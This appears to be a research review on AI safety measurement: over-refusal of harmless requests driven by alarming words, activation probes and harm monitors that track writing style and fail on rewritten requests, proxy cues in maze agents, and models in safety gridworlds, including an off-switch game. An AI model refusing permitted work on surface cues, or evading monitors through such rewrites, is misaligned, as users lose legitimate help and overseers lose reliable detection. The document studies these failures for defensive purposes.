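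The percentages are also less exact than they look, because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Such searches can overcount or undercount refusals. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, a similar search counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Jordan found that a search for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% over all the test sets, whereas the judges put it at 20.9%. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. Errors of that size would not change the conclusion about the maths problems, but they could matter for the smaller differences.

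### The stock sentence and the reason

Kim and Kim varied the replies in the training examples. They compared replies with and without a stock refusal sentence (the statement), and also trained models on the statement alone and on explanations (rationales) that were more or less specific about the danger. The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless questions that two of their four models answered after training.

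| Training reply to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% |
| Statement only | 48% | 56% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% |
| Rationale in general terms | 66% | 69% |
| Rationale that names the harmful act | 80% | 83% |

The bottom two rows bear most directly on what the models learned. In the general version, the reply warns that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. In the specific version, it says that counterfeiting money is illegal. Naming the act connects the refusal to the part of the request that makes it harmful, and models trained this way were better at recognizing questions without that part. But Mistral-7B answered more requests in two harmful sets after training on specific rationales (6% and 8%) than after training on a statement followed by a rationale (1% and 0%).

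Adding a rationale to the stock statement made both models refuse more harmless questions. If the statement alone caused these refusals, the rationale should have reduced them. Kim and Kim argue that the statement encourages models to rely on superficial cues, and the difference between the first and third rows supports them. But the statement and the rationale evidently interact in a way their account doesn't explain.

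Position within the reply can also act as a cue. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier research showed safety training acts mostly on the first tokens a model produces, so whether it refuses depends heavily on how the reply begins. Kim and Kim's results are consistent with this. When they moved the stock statement from the beginning of the training replies to the middle or the end, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 39% to 58% and 60%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that even Olmo-3-7B, a base model without refusal training, refused harmless requests as well as harmful ones when its reply opened with "I'm sorry". A stock opening can therefore lead to a refusal that depends little on the content of the request.

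### The response to harm underneath

Despite these surface effects, models seem to respond strongly to harm itself. This response is easy to overlook because most of these experiments keep the harm constant.

The best evidence comes from comparisons that vary whether a request is harmful while keeping its vocabulary or subject matter similar. XSTest keeps the vocabulary similar, and even in 2023, every model that refused most of the harmful questions had a refusal rate 60 to 91 percentage points higher on those than on the harmless ones. JailbreakBench matches harmful and harmless requests by topic. In Jordan's tests, the six models refused 3% to 10% of the harmless requests and 70% to 96% of the harmful ones, not counting requests the filters stopped. A model that had only learned to avoid certain topics could not produce a difference that large.

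*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied real harm and alarming wording separately and found that harm affected refusal much more, though wording also had some effect. Sentence form has a small effect too. In *Mood Matters* (2026), commands and statements drew the most refusals, both when the request was harmful (98% to 100%) and when it was harmless (25% to 30%).

These figures suggest that the effect of harm is several times larger than the effect of one word, which was 3 to 28 points in Zhang and colleagues' synonym test. The comparison is rough because the models and requests were different, and because it sets obviously harmful requests against words chosen for their influence. Alarming words are likely to matter most when a request's harm is harder to judge, which an average over obvious cases does not show.

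Nor do false refusals rule out a correct internal judgement of harm, since Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harm and refusal.

### A crossed test for a current model

A tester can measure the effects of harm and wording together by writing requests for all four combinations.

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Asks for help hurting someone, in violent language | Asks for the same help in neutral language |
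| Harmless | "How do I kill the lights on stage?" | "How do I switch off the lights on stage?" |

Most existing test sets leave some cells of this table empty. López-Ávila and colleagues, for example, combined alarming words with many innocent settings, such as "shoot" in competitive games and "morphine" in academic chemistry, but that part of their work fills only the bottom left cell. The top right cell matters most for safety because a model that relies on alarming words would miss the harm there.

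Testing only extreme cases would reveal little about the effect of alarming words, because current models already refuse almost none of the obviously harmless questions and nearly all of the blatantly harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson offers a more useful design, a series of five requests that keep the same sentence structure while the intent gets steadily worse. One series starts with help setting a monthly budget and ends with a clear financial crime. The tester would write each request in both alarming and plain language, and expect wording to affect refusals mainly in the middle of the series.

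People who haven't seen the model's replies should rate how harmful each request is. If they rate the alarming version as worse than the plain one, the edit has changed the meaning and the tester should drop the pair. Because models react to different words, the tester should choose the alarming words for each model using a separate set of requests. A third version of each request, with one ordinary word swapped for another, would show how much any edit, alarming or not, changes the refusal rate. The requests should be new. Each needs perhaps ten replies, because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. The tester should record refusals by the model and blocks by a filter in separate columns.

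The tester can then calculate the two effects and their interaction, as for the red and blue lava, and plot refusal against severity, with one line for alarming wording and one for plain. The lines will rise and coincide if the model responds only to harm, and stay flat and far apart if it responds only to wording. With most current models, the tester will probably see two rising lines with a gap between them. If the model refuses an alarming request on the second rung as often as a plain one on the third, the alarming wording raises refusal as much as one step up in harm.

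## Do probes for harmful requests read harm or writing style?

A model's refusals depend on both its judgement of a request and its reaction to particular words, so some researchers have tried to read the judgement directly from the network's activations. Their results seem to conflict. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted a direction in each of 12 small models using only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On average, the harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in about 98% of pairs, and in at least 96% when the harmful requests came from collections not used for fitting. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained similar probes on larger models from the same families, and one of them flagged none of the requests in an unfamiliar collection of dangerous ones.

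Style could explain both results. Harmful and harmless requests usually come from different collections, which differ in length, phrasing and punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone was almost enough to tell AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, from Alpaca, a set of ordinary ones, and therefore removed it before fitting the directions. Other differences in style could remain. For example, the directions separated AdvBench from XSTest's harmless prompts slightly better than from Alpaca, even though the XSTest prompts contain alarming words. This may be because AdvBench consists of instructions and XSTest mostly of questions.

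### From 98% to zero

Wang and colleagues used seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They recorded the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each request, then trained each probe on these states to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of harmless ones. The probes were support vector machines, classifiers that find the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. Their accuracy on new requests from the same two collections was consistently above 98%.

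They then tested the probes on other collections. The harmless training requests came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Harmful training set | Familiar collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
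| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0.4–15% |

The Dolly column is less reassuring than it looks, because a probe that called everything harmless would score 100% there.

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from individual words or short runs of words. On familiar data, these classifiers did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracies of 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. The familiar test was therefore too easy to show whether a probe had learned anything beyond word patterns. The similar scores don't prove that the probes also relied on words, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

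To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original collections classified 8% to 37% of these rewrites correctly. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, changing the sentence form but not the harmless meaning, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions as harmful.

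### What 8% accuracy means

The rewrites are harmless, so their correct label is "benign". An accuracy of 8% therefore means the probe labelled 92% of them malicious.

The paper is confusing about what "accuracy" means for the rewrites. Wang and colleagues write in one table caption that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on them, although both the table and the main text report a collapse. They also write that a probe that understood harm should do worse on the rewrites than on the originals. That would make sense only if "accuracy" meant the share labelled malicious, and then 8% would be a good result. But they explain that accuracy recovered on the paraphrases when the probes correctly identified the content as benign, so "accuracy" must mean the share labelled correctly.

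Converting all the results into the share of requests flagged as malicious gives something close to a crossed design.

| Request | Sentence form of the harmful training set | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | About 99% flagged (originals) | 0–43% flagged (HarmBench, AdvBench) |
| Harmless | 63–92% flagged (rewrites) | 0–17% flagged (paraphrases) |

Changing the form had a much larger effect than removing the harm. The top right cell is not directly comparable to the others, though, because its probes were trained on different data and its requests differ in more than form. Having GPT-4o paraphrase the harmful originals with the same instructions would have given a proper comparison.

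The rewrites also have flaws. The researchers told GPT-4o to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, which produces odd phrases like "a bread", and a probe might react to the oddness. The paraphrases may have done well partly because Alpaca is also machine-written, so GPT-4o's paraphrases could resemble the harmless training data. The probe would then still be responding to style, but to the style of the harmless data.

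### What a style-reading probe leaves open

These experiments are strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on style, but they don't show that the networks lack a signal of harm. Training a probe rewards any direction that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If most of the harmful examples are questions and most of the harmless ones are commands, a direction that represents questions may separate them more widely than a direction that represents harm. In that case, the probe would find the direction for questions even if the network also contained one for harm.

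Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They asked three of the models in text whether each request was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and for nearly all the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding.

Asking the models directly whether a request is harmful doesn't quite prove that the probes' activations contained a harm signal, because the question may cause a model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't have. The direct test also left out the rewrites and XSTest, so it doesn't show how well the models would have done when form or vocabulary was misleading. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence that some models represent harm without being asked about it, because they used a harmfulness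 direction found in activations from ordinary requests.

### A misplaced threshold or a bad ranking

A probe gives each request a score, and a threshold converts the score into a label. Low accuracy can mean that the probe ranks requests badly, or that it ranks them correctly but its threshold is in the wrong place. The table shows two made-up probes that flag requests scoring above zero.

| Probe | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Harmful requests flagged |
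|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1, −2, −4 | −3, −5, −6 | 0 of 3 |
| B | −2, −4, −6 | −1, −3, −5 | 0 of 3 |

Neither probe catches any of the three harmful requests. Lowering probe A's threshold to −2.5 would catch two of them without a false alarm. Probe B ranks a harmless request as the most dangerous, so any threshold low enough to catch a harmful request would also flag that harmless one.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking without a threshold. It is the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request, that the probe puts in the right order:

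AUC = (pairs in which the harmful request scores higher) / (all pairs)

Probe A gets eight of its nine pairs right, for an AUC of 0.89, and probe B gets three of its nine right, for an AUC of 0.33. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so we can't say exactly how much of the collapse came from misplaced thresholds. Their results for Dolly suggest that thresholds don't explain all of it. A probe that scores harmful requests above harmless ones should normally flag a larger share of the harmful ones, whatever its threshold. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless requests than of HarmBench's harmful ones. The probe that flagged nothing in HarmBench flagged about 10% of Dolly, so its AUC on those two collections was at most 0.9 and may have been far lower.

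A good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful filter either, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, Google's safety classifier ShieldGemma had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. Llorente-Saguer's directions caught about 80% at the same false-alarm rate.

### How much can the text alone explain?

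In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models without instruction tuning, using XSTest, whose harmful and harmless questions share alarming words. Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of question it had not trained on, such as figures of speech, together with its harmful counterpart. The probes' AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. In these tests, at least, the probes used something that the text classifier could not learn from the same few hundred questions.

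The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests and 29% to 42% of the ones that only sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. OR-Bench's harmless set probably contains a few harmful requests, so some of the apparent false alarms may be correct.

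The threshold also did not transfer to new data. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's harmful questions, it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench, which generally received lower scores. So a probe can both rank requests less accurately and have a misplaced threshold on the same new data.

A word-counting classifier may also be too weak a baseline. If it is trained on 450 questions, it has no information about words that don't appear in them, whereas a probe can use everything the language model has learned about English. The probe could do better because the model distinguishes a Python process from a person, even if the model has no signal specific to harm. A fairer baseline would also have general information about language.

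In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models against two kinds of text classifier trained on the same examples. One kind counted words, giving more weight to rare ones. The other used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate language model produces to summarize a sentence's meaning. The test requests were rewritten versions of existing harmful and harmless ones. The word counter ranked requests better than Zhao and colleagues' original filter in every model when the filter read activations at the end of the request, where they had found their harm signal. Trained probes did about as well as the sentence-embedding classifiers but no better.

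When a probe only matches an embedding classifier, its score is not evidence of a richer judgement inside the larger model. The match doesn't show that the probe detects only style, because harm is part of a sentence's meaning and both classifiers may have learned something about it.

Mishra and colleagues also checked whether the activations predicted the model's refusal instead of the harm in the request. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the AUC of A's harm score for predicting A's refusals on those requests, and π_BA the same for B. Their test statistic is

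Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Π is 0 if both scores measure only the request, because they then rank the disputed requests in the same order. B answered every disputed request that A refused, so the better this ranking fits A's refusals, the worse it fits B's, by the same amount. Π is positive if each score follows its own model's refusals. When the score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with words of refusal, Π was 0.45 to 0.49. Scores from the end of the request mostly passed this test, which supports Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm and refusal are separate at that point.

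Scores from the end of the whole prompt caught 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. But these scores followed the model's decision to refuse. Part of their advantage came from refusals in unusual words, which the researchers' phrase search had counted as answers.

### Keeping whole sources out of training

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much higher a probe scores when its test prompts come from the same datasets as its training prompts. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent might read. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a probe is trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing.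 Across four models, the gap was 0.080 to 0.165.

A probe could easily have relied on which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier could identify the dataset with 89% accuracy from raw activations, or 96.6% from sparse autoencoder features. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so identifying the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt correctly.

Fomin nevertheless does not claim that such shortcuts caused the gap. To look for them, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and measured how much of each feature's weight survived:

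r_j = min over i of [w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets]

Here w_j is the classifier's weight on feature j. A low r_j means the feature was useful mainly because one particular dataset was present. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 kept no more than half their weight, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features made up for the loss. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made performance on unseen datasets slightly worse overall. Performance rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, so some of those directions probably also carried information about harm.

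The gap may also have causes other than style. Leaving out a dataset sometimes leaves out a whole kind of attack, and a probe that recognizes requests for weapons may miss a hidden instruction to forward someone's emails. That would be a failure on a new type of hazard, as when the agent that avoids lava falls into a pit. Fomin also scored each left-out dataset with a different probe, then calculated a single AUC from all the scores. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, this pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks the examples in its own left-out dataset well.

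SIREN, a detector from the University of Toronto and other universities, did better than existing tools on an unseen collection. It selects informative neurons from every layer of a language model and feeds them to a small classifier. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe. They measured F1, which combines the share of harmful items a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On seven familiar collections, SIREN averaged 85.6% to 86.7%, while guard models built from the same language models averaged 70.7% to 83.4%.

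The unseen collection, Think, contains reasoning and answers that three models produced in response to harmful prompts. People then labelled what was unsafe. SIREN's F1 was on average 11.2% higher than that of the guard models in the largest size tested. Jiao and colleagues infer that SIREN learned general features of harm instead of surface patterns.

All the texts in Think respond to harmful prompts, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting a dangerous topic. But safe answers to such prompts are probably often refusals, which have a recognizable style. A detector could beat guard models by relying on that style, so a word counter trained on the same seven collections would have been a more relevant baseline.

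### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to make harm easier for a probe to detect by adding a short instruction after the user's message. Both work for Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in such monitors. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and always tested on datasets left out of training. The probe read the activations at the end of the added text. The system then discarded that text so that it did not affect the reply.

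Some versions told the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, compared with adding nothing.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
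| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as the real labels did, so the gain can't depend on mentioning malice in the instruction. Telling the model to classify seems to make the difference between malicious and benign prompts more consistent across datasets, though David and Fomin don't know why. They suggest trying the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. If that probe also improved, the instruction would be making many properties easier to read, not just harm.

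The real labels did help when false alarms were limited to 1%. They raised the share of malicious prompts that the Llama probe caught by about 20 percentage points, while the labels A and B lowered it by about 8. On HarmBench, the probe caught 24% with no added text, 45% with the real labels and 5% with A and B. The two instructions gave almost the same AUC there, so AUC again did not reflect a large difference in how many prompts the probe caught.

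David and Fomin "make no claim that the probe reads ground-truth harmfulness", and their caution is justified. Their experiment shows that the ranking carries over better to new datasets, but a cue shared by many datasets would carry over too.

Their results also help explain the near-zero scores on HarmBench and AdvBench. Even with no added text, their probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on HarmBench and about 0.98 on AdvBench. Part of the difference from Wang and colleagues' results comes from the measure, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. In Fomin's earlier study, a Llama probe with a standard threshold caught only 43% of HarmBench, while David and Fomin's similar probe on the same model had an AUC of 0.81. The training data probably matters too, because Wang and colleagues' probes learned from a single harmful collection and the Zenity probes from many. In a single collection, the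 writers' habits always appear alongside harm, so a probe can learn the habits instead, just as a model can memorize the location of lava that never moves.

### A coin the agent may not represent

When a probe fails because of style, the information may still be somewhere in the network, but a game-playing agent may lack it altogether. Trinh and colleagues suspected this of their CoinRun agent, which ran past coins that were not in their usual place. Besides the helper network that asked for advice near ledges, they trained an anomaly detector on the agent's internal features from ordinary levels, expecting it to react when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. They found no link between the coin appearing there and the detector's requests for help. When they used the agent's uncertainty about its next move as the signal instead, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall,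 after it had missed the coin.

An earlier suggestion was that a different CoinRun agent represented coins but gave them little weight. Researchers had used levels with displaced coins to look for the features that most affected that agent's value estimate. A coin feature could have been active in those levels but affected the estimate too little to be found. It might also have responded less strongly to a coin in an unusual place.

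A probe could distinguish these explanations. If the agent represents coins but mostly ignores them, a probe on a late layer should reliably detect a displaced coin, and strengthening the direction the probe finds might send the agent toward the coin. If that layer doesn't represent the coin, the probe should do no better than one trained on the same layer of a network with random weights. The two agents had different training, so both explanations could be correct, one for each agent.

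When a probe for harm fails the same way on a language model, however, a poor choice of the probe's training examples is a more likely explanation than a missing concept. The model learned to predict text about both harmful and harmless acts, and distinguishing them often helps with that prediction.

### What a convincing probe study would need

The harmful and harmless requests should match in style. Researchers could write each request in several forms, such as a question, a command and a short story, with a harmful and a harmless version of each. The same people or the same model should write both versions, and separate raters should check each for harm and naturalness. Researchers could then train the probe on questions and commands and test it on stories. Rephrasing the harmful requests as carefully as the harmless ones would add the condition missing from Wang and colleagues' design.

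The test should also use sources left out of training, each with both harmful and harmless requests, so that recognizing the source doesn't reveal whether a request is harmful. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the test data. They should report the AUC for each source and the share of harmful requests caught at a low false-alarm rate, so that readers can tell a misplaced threshold from a bad ranking.

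A word counter and a sentence-embedding classifier should train on the same examples as the probe. Tsatsos combined matched vocabulary, an outside source and a text-only comparison, but did not test whether the model uses what the probes detect.

For that causal test, the researchers could repeat Zhao and colleagues' steering test with the probe's direction, using random directions as a baseline. They would also steer along a style direction, computed from harmless requests written in two different forms. If the probe's direction changes the model's judgement of harm for requests in every form and the style direction doesn't, the probe has probably found something the model uses to judge harm. If both change it, the model's own judgement may depend on style.

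## Is learned avoidance one rule or several cues at once?

An agent can recognize lava and also have memorized where lava usually is. Both habits prevent deaths in training, so training can strengthen both without forcing the network to discard either. The agent may then respond to the lava itself in some situations and to its usual location in others. Language models behave somewhat like this when real harm in a request and a single word in it both make refusal more likely. The CoinRun agent that researchers partly blinded to buzzsaws still had other ways of detecting them.

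Anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent still needs an answer, because when lava turns up in a new place, the agent either goes around it or dies, whatever else its network contains. Researchers can also measure which influence prevails in the agent's behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their maze agents on both the intended goal and the proxy goal, without using the proxy in training. The scores suggested that agents failing at the intended goal were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

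These positions are compatible because the mixture account describes what a network contains, while a safety decision depends on which part controls the next move in a given situation.

### A mouse with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a mouse agent from the cheese experiments that had always found its cheese in the top right corner region during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the same network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner.

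The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict which. They ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside its training region and the routes to cheese and corner split at some point, the "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it had not been fitted to:

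P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃]))

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner, d₂ the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ the straight-line distance between those same two points. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ were all negative, so the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was far from the corner or the decision square.

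An efficient agent would use the number of steps and ignore straight-line distance, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues therefore suggest that seeing cheese nearby makes the network pursue it. The evidence for this is weak. Dropping straight-line distance (d₃) lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its weight was zero or positive in 4 of 13 networks trained with other cheese regions, while the other two weights were negative in all 13.

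### A signal that doesn't always decide

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of these channels marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse used them, they replaced the channels' activations in one maze with those from another. Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice largely through the cheese's location, but they also carry something else, because the move sometimes changed even when the location didn't.

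A second comparison gave a weaker result. Across every open square in 30 mazes, the replacement changed move probabilities by an average of 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and 0.88% when it was the same. Replacing 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Perhaps the cheese's location makes little difference at most squares because there is only one sensible way forward.

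The copied signal did not always control where the mouse went. When the signal indicated that the cheese was near the top right corner, the mouse went there, but when it indicated somewhere far away, such as the bottom right, the mouse mostly headed for its old corner.

Editing a single activation gave similarly partial control. The researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. It did so less reliably the farther the target was from the route to the corner. They measured this with the average probability per step, as a geometric mean, of walking directly to the target:

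P_path = [π(a₁) × π(a₂) × … × π(a_n)]^(1/n)

Over all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the per-step probability of staying on the path averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for editing all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour is only 0.647¹⁰, or about 1.3%. Moving the real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting the cheese.

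The researchers could also adjust the influence of each destination separately. In 100 mazes, subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese, made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to head there. Both effects appeared in an example that applied both changes, as one would expect if the two influences were partly independent. But reversing either change, by adding the cheese vector or subtracting the corner vector, had no noticeable effect.

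### Mixed cues in other agents

Brown and Young found that adding up the values of separate features predicts their agents' choices fairly well. They first gave every coloured shape a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B given by

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[score(A) − score(B)]))

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Brown and Young then estimated the scores from the agents' training histories alone, treating each score as the sum of a value for the shape and a value for the colour. These estimates still predicted about 88% of the favourites. An agent trained to find a red cross thus becomes somewhat attracted to both crosses and red things, and what else is in the maze determines which attraction shows in its choices. The sum is an approximation, since a separate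 score for each object fitted the choices better, though it required more than twice as many numbers.

Language-model agents can combine cues too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on navigating grids written as text. Mirroring or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't tied to particular layouts. But it was drawn to keys that opened nothing. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half if it had chosen evenly between the routes.

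A network may also store several targets in the same place. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a follow-up to the mouse study, describes an agent that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order. With all the locks removed, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Raising every activation in one layer by 4.8 made it take the green key first 94% of the time. The first layer had separate channels for detecting particular keys, but in later layers the same channels responded to all the keys at different levels. So a researcher might find no dedicated lava channel in the middle of a network, even if the agent distinguishes lava perfectly well. According to the post, changing activations this way may also work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

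Models that reason in words sometimes notice a danger and go ahead anyway. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on risky tasks, noticing a risk alone did not make a model's actions safe, and most of the improvement came when the model explicitly assessed the risk. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found answers to multi-image puzzles that included safety considerations but still gave the harmful procedure.

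### What a mixture does to each test

A tester who moved the cheese only slightly would probably conclude that the mouse had learned to find cheese, while one who always moved it to the far side of the maze would be more likely to conclude that the mouse had memorized the corner. A yes-or-no verdict from a few edits therefore depends on which conditions the tester sampled. A score on randomized levels has the same weakness, because it averages over conditions in whatever proportions the generator produces them. A test on a new hazard type can also mislead if the agent avoids a pit right beside it but follows an old route when the pit is farther away.

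Looking inside the network carries a different risk, because the network can use a signal even when something else determines the move. If a researcher deletes the lava signal in a situation where the old location already controls the agent, its behavior won't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the agent never uses the signal.

### Mapping where each influence prevails

A tester could report the conditions under which the hazard or the cue has more influence, rather than give a single verdict. Suppose an agent reaches a fork and must choose between a short branch that crosses a tile and a detour, and can't turn back after choosing. In training, lava was nearly always on the left. The tester makes the tile lava or ordinary floor, puts the short branch on the left or the right, and varies the number of steps from the fork to the tile. In the first four columns, the made-up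 percentages show how often the agent takes the detour.

| Steps to tile | Lava, left | Lava, right | Floor, left | Floor, right | Hazard effect | Place effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% | 12% | 4% | 90 | 5 |
| 3 | 97% | 75% | 45% | 5% | 61 | 31 |
| 6 | 94% | 30% | 80% | 6% | 19 | 69 |
| 9 | 92% | 8% | 90% | 6% | 2 | 84 |

The effects come from the same calculation as for red and blue lava. At three steps, for example:

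hazard effect = [(97 − 45) + (75 − 5)] / 2 = 61 points

The lava has more influence at one and three steps, and the old location has more at six and nine. The pattern is clear, since with 100 runs of each combination, chance would typically move an effect by five points at most. The tester should add runs at four and five steps to find where the old location starts to have more influence than the lava.

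The map also answers the deployment question. When lava is on the right, the agent dies in 3%, 25%, 70% and 92% of runs, from the nearest tile to the farthest. If 70% of such lava in actual use is one step past the fork, 20% three steps, 8% six and 2% nine, the death rate is

0.70 × 3 + 0.20 × 25 + 0.08 × 70 + 0.02 × 92 ≈ 14.5%

If all four distances are equally common, it is 47.5%. The agent is the same in both cases.

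The map doesn't show why the agent fails at nine steps. The agent may not detect lava that far away, or it may detect the lava and follow the old habit anyway. A probe could help distinguish these cases, as with the displaced coin. If the probe detects lava as reliably at nine steps as at one, the habit is probably outweighing the signal, and training with lava in more places is a better remedy than improving the agent's vision.

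Distance is only a guess at the condition that matters. Mini and colleagues tried 11 features of their mazes before settling on three, and someone testing lava avoidance could search the same way and check the result on new runs. Arghal and colleagues made a similar map by breaking down their agent's accuracy by grid size, wall density and distance to the goal, but it shows skill rather than competing cues. In a few cases, testers can read the conditions directly from the policy without sampling, as with the decision tree in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. A map goes out of date when developers retrain the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a new random seed alone can switch an agent's preference from colour to shape.

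### Right action, wrong reason

Even on a detailed map, an agent's action can look correct but rest on a mistake. Çağatan and Zhao found a clear case when they converted the nine 2017 safety gridworlds into text for language models. Their prompts gave only the grid, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, with no mention of goals, rewards or dangers. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. In some games, the reward the agent receives (the observed reward) differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The table shows both rewards for two of these games and the single score for the lava world.

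| Model | Off-switch, hidden | Off-switch, observed | Supervisor, hidden | Supervisor, observed | Lava world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 | 0.4 | 14.8 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 | 13.4 | 28.1 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 | 5.4 | 22.5 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 | 12.3 | 25.8 | −6.5 |

In the off-switch game, a tile marked I may shut the agent down, and a safe agent neither avoids nor disables it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has by far the best hidden score, but in its written reasoning it treated the I as an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and after the shutdown it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". The model did what the designers wanted without understanding that it was allowing itself to be shut down.

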